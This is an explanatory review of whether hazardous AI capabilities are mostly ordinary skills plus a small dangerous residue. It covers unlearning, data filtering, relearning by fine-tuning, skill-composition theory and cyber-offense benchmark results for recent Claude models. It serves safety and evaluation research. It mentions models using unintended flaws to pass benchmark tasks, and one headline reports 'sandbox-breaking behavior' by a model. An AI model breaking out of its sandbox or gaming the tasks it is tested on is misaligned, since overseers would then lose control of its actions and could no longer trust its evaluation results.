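# Whether dangerous AI capabilities are mostly ordinary skills plus a small hazardous part

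## The claim and how the hazardous part can be measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can write software, explain how a virus replicates and plan a laboratory experiment. The same abilities could help someone break into a computer network or make a pathogen more dangerous. Knowledge and tools that can be used for both good and harm are called *dual-use*. Vaccine manufacturers know some of what a maker of biological weapons would need to know, and people who defend computer systems study the same weaknesses as people who attack them. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a paper on measuring and removing hazardous knowledge in language models, warns that removal may harm defenders as much as attackers, especially in cybersecurity.

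How much usefulness a model loses when a dangerous skill is removed depends on how much of that skill is specific to the danger. One view is that very little of it is. Writing an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software) would then be mostly ordinary programming, and enhancing a pathogen would be mostly ordinary biology and laboratory reasoning. An optimist could conclude that a developer can remove the small hazardous part and keep a model about as useful as before, while a pessimist might expect someone to restore that part with little effort, since the model would still have most of the skill. The claim is vague enough that two people can accept it and still expect opposite results from the same experiment.

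*Shared skills* are the abilities that both a hazardous task and benign tasks require, such as reading code or planning an experiment. The *hazard-specific residue* is whatever else the hazardous task requires.

### Models, loss and training

A language model is a computer program that reads text and assigns a probability to each *token* (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its output depends on its *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that determine how it combines its inputs. Academic experiments mostly use models with tens of millions to about ten billion parameters; leading commercial models are much larger.

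The parameters start out random. In *pretraining*, developers run the model over an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. After each batch, an algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next words more probable. Developers don't need to label the text as biology or programming. The model learns biology because knowing biology helps it predict text about biology.

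*Loss* measures how bad the model's predictions are. For one word, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, about 0.69 if it was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The loss on a whole text is the average over its words.

Loss on real text cannot fall to zero, because writers have choices about what to say next. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) splits expected loss into the entropy of the language, which no model can get below, and an excess, or *reducible loss*, that comes from the model's inaccurate predictions. The paper uses an example of Winograd's, in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Any human reader knows that "they" means the councilmen. A model that gives equal probability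 to the councilmen and the demonstrators has a loss of 0.69 on that question, all of it reducible. Gains in ability therefore lower the reducible loss, even when the change is small compared with the total.

Reducible loss shrinks predictably as models grow. Arora and Goyal quote the scaling law for the Chinchilla models, in which total loss is roughly 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.61 is the irreducible loss, and multiplying both N and D by ten roughly halves the rest.

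*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of texts, for instance to make it follow instructions or to teach it a specialist subject. Anyone who has a model's parameters can fine-tune it to restore a dangerous capability that the developer removed.

### Two claims in one

The idea of a thin hazardous layer combines two claims. The *thinness claim* is that a hazardous capability consists of ordinary skills plus a small hazardous part. The *separability claim* is that ordinary training on web text would store this part separately in the network, where a developer could find it and switch it off without affecting anything else. Because thinness is a property of the task and separability depends on how a network stores what it learns, two networks that do the same task equally well could differ in separability.

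The hazardous part of a capability can be small without occupying its own separate components in the model. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tried to cut a general model with about one billion parameters down to a specialist in predicting Python code. They ranked the model's components by their estimated influence on the Python loss and removed the least influential ones. If Python knowledge sat in its own set of neurons, this should have worked much better than removing components at random, but after moderate retraining the two procedures gave the same performance. They used a simple pruning method and do not rule out that a better one would find more structure, but the result does not depend on whether Python is a large or small part of the model's knowledge.

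The opposite combination is also possible, at least in theory. If a hazardous task required an entire technical literature with its own notation and no other use, the residue would be thick. A network might still store it separately, because no other text would require it.

A toy experiment in the same paper comes closest to showing that the two claims can vary independently. The researchers trained small networks on two families of puzzles. In each puzzle, the network had to determine whether the number of ones among certain input bits was odd or even, and the two families used different bits. The researchers then pruned each network as much as they could while preserving its skill at one family. Often some skill at the other family survived and could be recovered with a little retraining. In other runs it was permanently lost. The outcome depended heavily on the random seed, which sets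 the arbitrary starting point of training. Because the puzzles were the same in every run, they could not by themselves determine whether a network's solutions to the two families could be separated.

If the hazardous part of a capability is small but closely tied to benign skills, removing it would damage those skills too. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the usual outcome of standard *unlearning*, meaning methods that change a trained model so that it loses selected knowledge. Hazardous and benign tasks share vocabulary, syntax and ways of reasoning, so an update aimed at one also affects the other through shared parameters. This is an argument against separability, but the hazardous part could still be small. A small hazardous part may even be harder to separate, because the more a hazardous task relies on ordinary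 science, the more it overlaps with benign tasks.

### Four ways to measure the residue

"Small" needs a unit, and researchers have at least four to choose from.

The crudest measure is the share of training tokens that deal with the hazard. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models of 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text plus about 40 million tokens from each of four specialised fields, including virology and cybersecurity. Each field thus made up about 0.25% of the text. The researchers chose this proportion, so it is not an estimate of what the web contains. Most virology papers are harmless, so the hazardous share would be smaller still.

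The score gap between models of equal general ability is closer to what people usually mean by the residue. If two models do equally well on general tests but only one has seen the hazardous text, the difference between their scores on a test of the hazard is the residue's contribution. In practice the test is nearly always a *proxy benchmark*, a set of questions close to the hazard, because testing the hazard itself would be unsafe. The gap therefore excludes any part of the residue that the proxy misses, such as the knack of getting a procedure to work.

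*Relearning cost* is the further training a model needs to gain or regain a removed capability. A model that has every shared skill and lacks only the small hazardous part should need little. Roland and colleagues trained each of their models on 512 text sequences, about half a million tokens, from the field it was supposed to lack, and recorded its best result during this training. They describe this as the budget of a limited adversary and expect that more training would give part of the capability even to a model that never saw the field during pretraining.

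The amount of hazardous text needed to train a dangerous capability into a model also depends on why the model lacks it. Some unlearning methods hide knowledge without erasing it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) mentions experiments in which a model that had unlearned answers about biological hazards recovered them through further training on unrelated, benign information. The model needed no hazardous text, probably because unlearning had left the hazardous part of the capability in place rather than because there was no hazardous part.

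Finally, one can count the parameters that a developer must remove before the capability disappears. Switching off part of a network to see what it loses is called *ablation*. The models of Roland and colleagues keep each specialised field in a removable module of 49.2 million parameters, about 6% of the size of the main model. The module's size is also a design choice, and a smaller one might have worked. Still, the same field accounts for 0.25% of the text and about 6% of the parameters, so two reasonable measures of how thin it is differ by a factor of about 25.

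The four measures diverge for several reasons. A single page may contain the one step that a reader could not have worked out, so a tiny share of the text can produce a wide score gap. A large share may produce no gap if its thousands of pages only repeat what a competent model would infer anyway. A small body of knowledge can take little training to relearn but a lot of pruning to remove, if the network has spread it over components that also serve other functions.

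*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) repeats others' criticisms of unlearning that apply fairly well to these measures. Capabilities are hard to define, which undermines any measure based on a score gap. They are hard to remove without side effects, so a count of removed parameters includes some that harmless skills depend on. They are also hard to trace to particular training data, so nobody knows which texts to count.

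Tracing a capability to its texts may even be impossible in principle. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) distinguishes knowledge, which is typically localised, from capabilities, which arise when a model integrates many pieces of knowledge from different domains. A harmful capability might then emerge from pieces that all look harmless. In that case, the share of hazardous text would be zero. *Data filtering* (removing selected text before training) would find nothing to remove, so a model trained on filtered data would score the same as one trained on everything. A finding of "no residue" on these two measures would be accurate, but the model would still have the harmful capability.

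### The compute ratio

Several of the experiments on this question report losses, and differences in loss are hard to interpret. Early in training, loss falls quickly and a gap of 0.1 may correspond to very little work. Late in training the same gap may stand for a large part of the whole run. Roland and colleagues therefore convert loss into training effort. Their *compute ratio* is

CR = L⁻¹(loss of the tested model) / L⁻¹(loss of the baseline)

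The baseline is an ordinary model of the same size trained on all the data. L maps its training steps to its loss on one field, say virology, and L⁻¹ maps a loss back to the number of steps at which the baseline reached it. To get the curve L, the researchers evaluate the baseline about 100 times during training and fit A(s + s₀)^−α to the results, where s is the number of steps and A, s₀ and α are constants for that field. They then look up the tested model's final loss on this curve and divide.

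The baseline's ratio is 1 by definition. A model with a ratio of 0.6 predicts virology text as well as the baseline did after 60% of its training. Ideally, removing virology while keeping everything else would give a ratio of 0 on virology text and at least 1 on all other text.

A ratio of 0.6 can correspond to a small gap in loss, even though it sounds as if two fifths of the capability is missing. Suppose, for illustration, that reducible loss falls as steps^−0.3. The tested model's reducible loss is then about 1.17 times the baseline's (0.6^−0.3), or 17% higher. For it to be twice as high, the ratio would have to drop to about 0.1. Roland and colleagues fit their curve to total loss, with no floor, so the exponent of 0.3 does not describe their data. The gap is smaller still as a share of total loss. For a model with 800 million parameters and 16 billion tokens, the Chinchilla formula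 gives a total loss of 2.56, of which about 0.95 is reducible, so a 17% rise in the reducible part adds roughly 6% to the total.

A 6% rise in average loss can still be harmful, because the average doesn't show where the damage falls. In a few sentences that Roland and colleagues chose as illustrations, removing a field raised the loss mainly on technical terms and barely changed it on grammar and everyday vocabulary. Suppose the rise in the worked case, about 0.16 per token, fell entirely on one token in twenty. The loss on each of those tokens would then rise by about 3.2, and the model would give the right word about 1/24 of its earlier probability. A reader who relied on the model would notice if those were the words that mattered.

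The ratio also changes with model size. Roland and colleagues find that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on a removed field widens as models grow. They suspect that small models mostly learn generic language structure, which is present in any text, whereas larger ones also learn what is specific to each field. If they are right, an estimate of the hazardous part from a small model will understate it for larger models.

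### Adding skills up and multiplying them

Loss is an average over tokens, so knowledge contributes to it additively, and a gap in one area raises the loss only in proportion to that area's weight in the average. Many real tasks are *conjunctive*, meaning that they fail if any one step fails. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the probability of completing the task is the product of the steps' probabilities of success.

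The table compares two measures for a task with four shared steps and one step specific to the hazard. The additive score is the average across the five steps, and the conjunctive probability is the chance of getting all five right.

| Each shared step | Specific step | Additive score | Conjunctive success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.52 |

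With the four shared steps at 0.9, raising the specific step from 0.05 to 0.8 lifts the additive score from 0.73 to 0.88. The same change lifts conjunctive success from 0.03 to 0.52, so an assistant that almost always failed now succeeds about half the time. The residue is only one step in five, but it can have a large effect on whether the whole task succeeds.

Improving the shared skills can raise success almost as much. With the specific step at 0.8, raising the shared steps from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts success from 0.05 to 0.52, without anyone gaining hazardous knowledge. A developer who tracks only the hazardous part would miss this increase. A given proportional improvement in shared skill counts four times because four steps depend on it. The specific step had the larger effect in the other comparison only because it started so low.

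Economists call this structure the O-ring model, from a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer, in which the failure of any one step in a chain of production ruins the product. David Autor, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), points out that making some steps more reliable raises the value of the steps that remain. In the example above, improving the specific step from 0.05 to 0.8 adds less than 5 percentage points to the chance of success when the shared steps are at 0.5, but 49 points when they are at 0.9. The same hazardous knowledge helps the more capable model about ten times as much, so a score gap means little unless it is reported with the level of general ability at which it was measured.

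Three complications affect the simple product in different ways. The first is that users have skills too. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* gives the example of a toxic molecule, whose synthesis depends on what the user knows as well as what the model can tell them. An expert may already know the specific step and need help only with the rest, while a novice may lack some routine laboratory skill that no filter would flag.

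If a user can see whether the specific step has worked and try again, ten independent attempts with a 0.05 chance each will succeed at least once about 40% of the time, which raises overall success from 0.03 to 0.26. Missing the hazardous part therefore offers less protection when feedback is cheap and fast, which varies a great deal between fields.

The steps may not be independent. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers taught a model skills as small, separate blocks of parameters. Two blocks that performed the same operation when used alone were not always interchangeable when other skills ran alongside them. A model could therefore handle each of the five steps alone but do worse on the full sequence than the product of the five success rates suggests.

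### What theories of skill composition predict

Whether a model can combine harmless skills into a hazardous capability depends partly on how training works, about which there are rival theories.

Arora and Goyal's account is the most favourable to the view that the data need not contain anything hazardous. They assume that each piece of text requires a few skills drawn at random from a very large set. They define *competence* at a skill as the fraction of comprehension questions that a model answers correctly on texts that require it. Competence at a pair or a foursome of skills is the same fraction on texts that require all of them. Each wrong answer counts against every skill that the text requires. They take the scaling laws as given and use the mathematics of random graphs to work out how far errors can cluster on particular skills.

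They conclude that a model learns to combine skills soon after it learns the individual skills. A tenfold increase in scale halves reducible loss, and the model is then at least as good at pairs of skills as it had been at single ones. After another tenfold increase, it is at least that good at groups of four. Ten thousand skills allow about 10^16 ordered groups of four, far more than any training set could contain, so the model must be handling combinations it has never seen. If a hazardous task were just an unusual combination of four ordinary skills, a model would learn it through ordinary scaling.

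There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this to hazards. The theory assumes that texts mix skills at random, which a dangerous procedure hardly does. Arora and Goyal also allow for specialised clusters of text, such as finance or science, but say they cannot predict how fast a model improves within any one of them. Hazardous literature would be a small cluster of this kind.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that knowledge comes in indivisible units, *quanta*, each of which a model has either learned or not. Some quanta help with prediction far more often than others. If the k-th most useful one helps on a fraction of the text proportional to k^−(α+1), and the model learns them in order of usefulness, then reducible loss after n quanta is proportional to n^−α. The loss falls smoothly because it combines the effects of thousands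 of small, sudden acquisitions.

This theory gives some hope that developers can keep hazardous skills out of a model. In one version, a model needs a certain number of examples to learn each quantum, so a skill that appears half as often needs twice as much data. The model would therefore learn a rarely useful hazardous part late. A filter that kept the number of examples of that part below the threshold would prevent the model from learning it, and because the quanta are independent, the model would lose nothing else.

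The evidence is suggestive at best. In an artificial dataset of 500 subtasks of varying frequency, networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. When predictions from real language models were grouped by the parameters they seemed to involve, the sizes of the groups fell off at about the expected rate, with a wide margin of error. Loss on most tokens also improves at several scales, which suggests that most predictions depend on several quanta at once. The paper concedes that it might make more sense to arrange quanta in a hierarchy, with some depending on others.

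Later work has mostly developed the idea that skills form a hierarchy. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) offers a "Domino" model as an alternative, and claims that its predictions of how loss scales with parameters and training steps fit published results somewhat better, though not fully. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) traces such domino effects to imbalance between tasks or to composition, where one skill builds on another. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) goes furthest, proposing that a model acquires an advanced skill only once it has all the prerequisites from the level below and at least one concept that belongs to the skill itself. This is close to a formal statement of the thinness claim, with a single concept as the small hazardous part. On this theory, withholding every such concept would block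 the skill completely.

In 2025 experiments by Michaud and colleagues, networks learned a compound puzzle only when they also trained on its four component puzzles. Of 40 networks trained on the compound and its components together, 27 learned the compound. None of the 40 trained on the compound alone learned it, even after two billion examples. Michaud and colleagues call the task contrived and doubt that effects this strong are general. But it illustrates how a learner that lacks broad skills can fail to learn a narrow one, which is one way for shared skills to make up most of a capability.

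Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, looked for the same ordering in real pretraining. They tracked 91 simple and compound tasks, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals, in models from 410 million to 13 billion parameters. In 54 of 76 cases, the compound task emerged no earlier than its components. Tasks also emerged in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. This similarity held only when they defined emergence as reaching a fixed level of accuracy.

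Another of their results bears more directly on hazards. They tried to use a model's internal representations of other tasks to predict how its accuracy on a compound task would develop. The average error was 0.135 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when predictions drew only on simple tasks than when they could also draw on other compound tasks. Compound tasks seem to have something in common that the simple tasks within them lack, and the obvious candidate is the need to combine skills.

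If combining steps is itself a skill, it matters whether that skill transfers from harmless tasks to hazardous ones. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that could solve certain algebra problems singly practised on chains of three to five through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct answers. The model learned to handle these longer chains if its earlier training had included some chains of two. Without that earlier training, practice brought no improvement, even though the model had every sub-skill. The paper notes that this conflicts with an earlier result by another group. The first result suggests that a model that has learned to chain steps in harmless work can extend that skill to longer chains, and might apply it to hazardous work too. *When Skills Fail to Compose* gives some reason to doubt that the skill transfers so freely, because training skills to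 work together helped mainly when each was paired with the same skills as in training. On that evidence, the hazardous part of a task could partly consist of practice at combining its specific steps, which a count of hazardous facts would miss.

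## Exploit-writing: what general programming skill supplies and what it does not

A cyberattack takes several steps, some much closer to ordinary programming than others. The attacker first has to find a *vulnerability*, a flaw that makes a program behave in ways its designers did not intend. The attacker then triggers the flaw with a suitable input, called a *proof of concept* because it shows that the flaw is real. This input often crashes the program, but a crash alone gives the attacker little. To gain control, the attacker has to build an *exploit*, which uses the flaw to do something useful, such as run commands on the victim's machine. An attack on an organisation usually also needs a *multi-stage operation*, which combines exploits with stolen passwords and configuration mistakes to move from one computer to the next.

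| Stage | Shared skills it draws on | Harmless work that uses them |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a vulnerability | Reading unfamiliar code, noticing what it wrongly assumes | Code review |
| Triggering a crash | Writing test inputs, running programs, debugging | Software testing |
| Building an exploit | Low-level programming, long series of experiments | Work on compilers and operating systems |
| Running a multi-stage operation | System administration, planning, recovering from errors | Maintaining a company network |

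Building the exploit is the stage that least resembles harmless work. An engineer who finds a crash fixes the fault, whereas an attacker has to make the broken program do something specific despite defences designed to prevent it. If exploit-writing has a specifically hazardous part, most of it should be at this stage. However, defenders build exploits too. According to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, one advanced model raised few false alarms partly because it could build exploits to check whether suspected flaws were real.

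### Exploit skill without cyber training

That model was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026 and at first available only to selected partners because of its skill at attacking software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) state that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for this skill. They attribute it to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and add that the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws.

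Success at writing exploits rose abruptly between Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when the researchers reran the experiment. They also ran both models on about 7,000 entry points (places where a program accepts input) in open-source software. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 crashes in the two mildest of five grades of severity and never took full control of a program. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in those two grades and took full control of ten programs. Under the conjunctive model of success, moderate improvements at every step produce this kind of jump in the final result, so the jump alone doesn't show that the model had acquired a separate skill of attacking.

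Anthropic's statement is weaker evidence than it may sound, because outsiders cannot check it and the word "explicitly" does not rule out a good deal of relevant practice. A model that trains on repairing faulty programs learns how programs fail, and its pretraining text presumably includes years of published security research. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has nevertheless come to a similar view. The Decoder reports that the institute regards cyberattack skills increasingly as a by-product of progress in autonomy and programming. It drew this conclusion after OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well in its tests as Mythos Preview.

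A comparison from July 2026 provides a better test. Anthropic states in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with the model, that it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic had also withheld such training from the previous model, Opus 4.8. Any improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 should therefore come from general progress. Anthropic also compares both with Mythos 5, the June 2026 successor to Mythos Preview. It ran the tests with the models' safeguards off, so the scores reflect ability and not willingness to help.

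The tests start the model at different points in an attack:

- OSS-Fuzz, an internal Anthropic test, covers about 830 entry points in 228 open-source projects. The model receives no clues about where the flaws are. It has to find a flaw, trigger it and get as far as it can towards control of the program.
- Firefox 147 begins with 50 categories of crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found in the browser's JavaScript engine. The model has to choose a promising crash and build an exploit from it, without having to get past the browser's outer defences. Each model makes 250 attempts.
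- ExploitBench, which Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley built, uses 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. The model receives the flawed version together with the patch that repairs it, and earns points for up to 16 milestones on the way to a complete exploit. Each model makes 410 attempts.
- CyScenarioBench, from the firm Irregular, consists of simulated multi-stage operations. Anthropic used nine of them.

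The last column of the table gives the share of the distance between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 that Opus 5 covered.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox 147, complete exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench, operations completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
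| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, complete exploits rose from 2 to 99 on ExploitBench and from 22 to 131 on Firefox 147. Anthropic says neither model had cyber training, so the improvement is strong evidence that the hazardous part of exploit-writing is small. A developer who relied only on leaving out such training to keep exploit skill low would have failed within one generation of models.

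The size of the improvement depends on how it is measured. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the average number of milestones reached on ExploitBench rose from 5.56 to 10.14, which is less than double, while the number of complete exploits rose about fiftyfold. The milestones suggest that Opus 4.8 already got about a third of the way, and that Opus 5 got far enough to finish fairly often. The jump in complete exploits therefore may not mean that Opus 5 had learned something entirely new.

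### Where Opus 5 fell short of Mythos 5

The same table can support the opposite reading. Opus 5 was as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws and causing crashes, but clearly worse at building exploits. General progress had closed the gap in the skill most like code review, but only part of the gap in the skill least like harmless work, which is where one would expect to find a hazardous part that general skill does not supply.

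The Firefox results show more precisely where Opus 5 falls behind Mythos 5, because Anthropic also counted attempts that gained partial control of the program. Opus 5 got at least that far in 218 of 250 attempts and Mythos 5 in 225, so Opus 5 was almost as good at choosing a crash and starting to exploit it. Anthropic describes this as a near-tie in finding vulnerabilities, which is a mistake because the test provides the crashes. Most of Opus 5's deficit came between partial control and a finished exploit. It completed an exploit in 60% of the attempts that gained at least partial control, compared with 98% for Mythos 5 and about 13% for Opus 4.8.

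Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-building, into a cyber version of its general capabilities index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

Epoch AI is much less sure that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding flaws. Just after selected companies received the model, 21 notable organisations recorded more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 average, by 142% in April 2026 and 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. A security startup claims that some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had presented as examples. In curl, a heavily audited code library that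 other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

Tests that give the model the flaw show most clearly that building an exploit is harder than the stages before it. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) found that every language model they tested on ExploitBench could reach or trigger the flaws. Only models since Opus 4.6 got further, and only Mythos Preview produced complete exploits under the standard set-up, for 21 of the 41 vulnerabilities. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 produced two complete exploits in OpenAI's own software environment.

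ExploitGym, a larger benchmark, had a similar outcome. It uses 898 known flaws in open-source programs, the V8 engine and the Linux operating system. The model receives the source code and an input that triggers the flaw, and has to use the flaw to run code it should not be able to run. Within two hours per task, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15. Not every flaw allows such an exploit, so the gap between their success rates is wider on the feasible tasks alone. The benchmark's designers told Epoch AI that they expected 60% to 70% of the tasks to be feasible, which would mean Mythos Preview solved roughly a quarter of those.

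The stages also overlap in practice. On another 69 ExploitGym tasks, Mythos Preview obtained the secret that marks success by exploiting a flaw other than the intended one. A model that searches for new flaws when the given one is hard to exploit is using discovery to help exploitation. Skill at building exploits also helps a model discard false alarms when it searches for flaws. Separate scores for the stages therefore understate how much each stage depends on skill at the others.

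A model's failure to build an exploit does not always indicate a lack of skill, since some flaws may permit nothing worse than a crash. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw that Mythos Preview found in software that isolates virtual machines from one another, but could not turn into a working exploit. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in a widely used video library, and the researchers themselves thought this flaw would be hard to exploit.

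### Whether missing cyber training explains the gap

SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents Opus 5's weaker exploitation ability as the intended result of avoiding offensive training. Comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5 would measure the effect of such training only if Mythos 5 had received it, and it is unclear whether it did. The training section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists web text, other datasets and model-generated text, followed by fine-tuning to give the model the character Anthropic wants. The section does not mention cybersecurity training, but it is too general to rule it out.

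Anthropic's statements about Mythos Preview suggest that the Mythos models' advantage came mostly from something other than cyber training. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview had no explicit cyber training and that Mythos 5 is only modestly better at exploit development. If both are true, cyber training can account for no more than that modest margin. Opus 5 even did slightly better than Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, averaging 10.14 milestones against 9.90, though Anthropic ran more attempts per flaw with Opus 5.

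Model size could explain the difference in exploitation between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, suspects that size was a key factor alongside the lack of cyber training, because larger models gain most on the most complex tasks. He also reports Anthropic's own index of general capability as 162.1 for Opus 5 and 161 for Fable 5, which is the same network as Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards. The two models are about equally capable by that measure, so their difference in exploitation could come from knowledge specific to attacks. But the index averages over many tasks, most of them shorter than building an exploit. If larger models are better at carrying out long sequences of steps, the difference would instead reflect a general ability that the index captures poorly.

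Some evidence suggests that persistence affects exploit-writing performance. In one version of ExploitBench, the software prompts the model to keep trying if it stops early. This raised Opus 5's average by 0.52 milestones, from 9.62 to 10.14, without giving it any new information. With the same prompting, Mythos 5 averaged 10.80, which is 0.66 more than Opus 5.

Model size cannot fully explain exploit skill either. Epoch AI notes that some published comparisons used an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good at cyber tasks as GPT-5.5. The version that partners received in April was much stronger. Versions saved at different points in one model's training normally have the same number of parameters, so the later training must have added a lot of exploit skill. Anthropic says that training did not explicitly target the skill.

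Pretraining raises a separate problem for measuring the residue. Anthropic's statement about Opus 5 concerns deliberate training on cybersecurity tasks, and the company does not claim to have removed security text from the web pages used in pretraining. Opus 5 was presumably trained on descriptions of old exploits and advice for defenders, so its results reflect both broad skills and whatever hazardous text the web contains. To test what a model could do with broad skills alone, a developer would have to filter the pretraining data.

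Opus 5's training data may also have included information about some of the flaws in the tests. The data extend to May 2026, by which time Mozilla had patched the Firefox vulnerabilities. ExploitBench uses flaws for which patches, and in some cases exploits, were already public. Carlini and colleagues warn that skill can be difficult to distinguish from memory on known vulnerabilities, so they concentrated on flaws that nobody had reported. Memory is less of a concern with OSS-Fuzz because its programs are fully patched, but the difference between the two models there could be due to chance. If they had been equally likely to complete an exploit, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 13 would still happen about one time in twenty.

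The apparent tie in discovery may be partly an artefact of the test as well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives Mythos 5.1 a discovery score of 78.7%, so three successive models scored within about one percentage point of one another. The remaining fifth of the targets may contain no flaw that anyone could find in this set-up, in which case the test would miss any difference above 80%. A later benchmark does separate strong models. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities and Opus 5.5 found 81.3%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). An engineer at Mozilla said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the discovery results of Mythos 5.1 on Firefox. The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 may therefore have existed in discovery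 too, even though OSS-Fuzz could not detect it.

### An attempt to reduce cyber skill on purpose

With Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, Anthropic went further than leaving out cyber training. It tried to weaken the model's cyber skill while leaving its other abilities intact. If the small hazardous part were easy to target in training, the model should have been good at programming but conspicuously bad at attacks.

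Opus 4.7 scored lower than the strongest models but kept much of its skill. It succeeded in 48.6% of attempts at the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level tasks, compared with 52.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder. Cheng and colleagues tested models on twelve *smart contracts*, programs that manage digital money, in which thieves had found flaws after the models' training data ended. Opus 4.7 was the only model besides Mythos Preview that could exploit one of them.

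These scores do not show how much the attempt achieved. Measuring that would require an otherwise identical Opus 4.7 that had not gone through the reduction, along with the general scores of both models. Without this comparison, 48.6% could mean that Anthropic removed a great deal of skill or almost none. In either case, the resulting model could solve nearly half of a set of expert security tasks.

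### Multi-stage operations

The UK AI Security Institute found little sign that being weaker at building exploits made Opus 5 weaker at complete operations. It tested an early version of the model on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks with a chain of weaknesses leading to a goal. It judged Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview to be similarly capable of attacking small company networks with weak security, once they had gained access.

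On a range called "The Last Ones", Opus 5 completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts. On "Doing Life", a similar network with some basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, but its average progress was lower than that of the two Mythos models. Only Mythos Preview has completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. On that range, Opus 5 got further on average than Mythos 5. The comparison can't be much more precise than "similar", because there were so few attempts and the models' order changes from one range to the next.

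Opus 5 may have done so well because of the weaknesses in these networks, which include outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, all common in real organisations. An intruder can often exploit such weaknesses with known methods, so the work is largely exploring the network, tracking what has been tried and choosing the next step. A competent system administrator has most of those skills. The ranges have no active defenders, which makes them easier to attack than a well-run company network.

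On CyScenarioBench, though, Opus 5 completed 33.7% of the operations and Mythos 5 completed 47.0%. This benchmark also tests planning and coordination, but it includes monitoring that reacts to the intruder, simulated employees and constraints the model has to respect. The difference could come from Opus 5's weaker exploit-building or from it being worse at adapting when a plan fails. The completion rate doesn't show which, because one failed step of either kind ends the operation. With only nine operations in the set, a couple of unusually hard ones could also account for much of the gap.

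How much of an operation is hazard-specific therefore depends heavily on the target. Ordinary administrative skill and known methods may be nearly enough to attack a neglected network, but attacking a modern browser also requires an exploit that gets past several layers of defence. Models differed most on this kind of exploit in 2026.

### Later models

The gap between Opus 5 and the Mythos models did not last long, but exploit skill first moved further ahead in Mythos 5.1, which was no better than Mythos 5 at discovering vulnerabilities on OSS-Fuzz. According to Anthropic, complete exploits on that test rose from 13 to 17, and the share of Firefox 147 attempts that produced a complete exploit rose from 88.4% to 98.0%. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5.1 produced 222 complete exploits in 410 attempts, two thirds more than Mythos 5.

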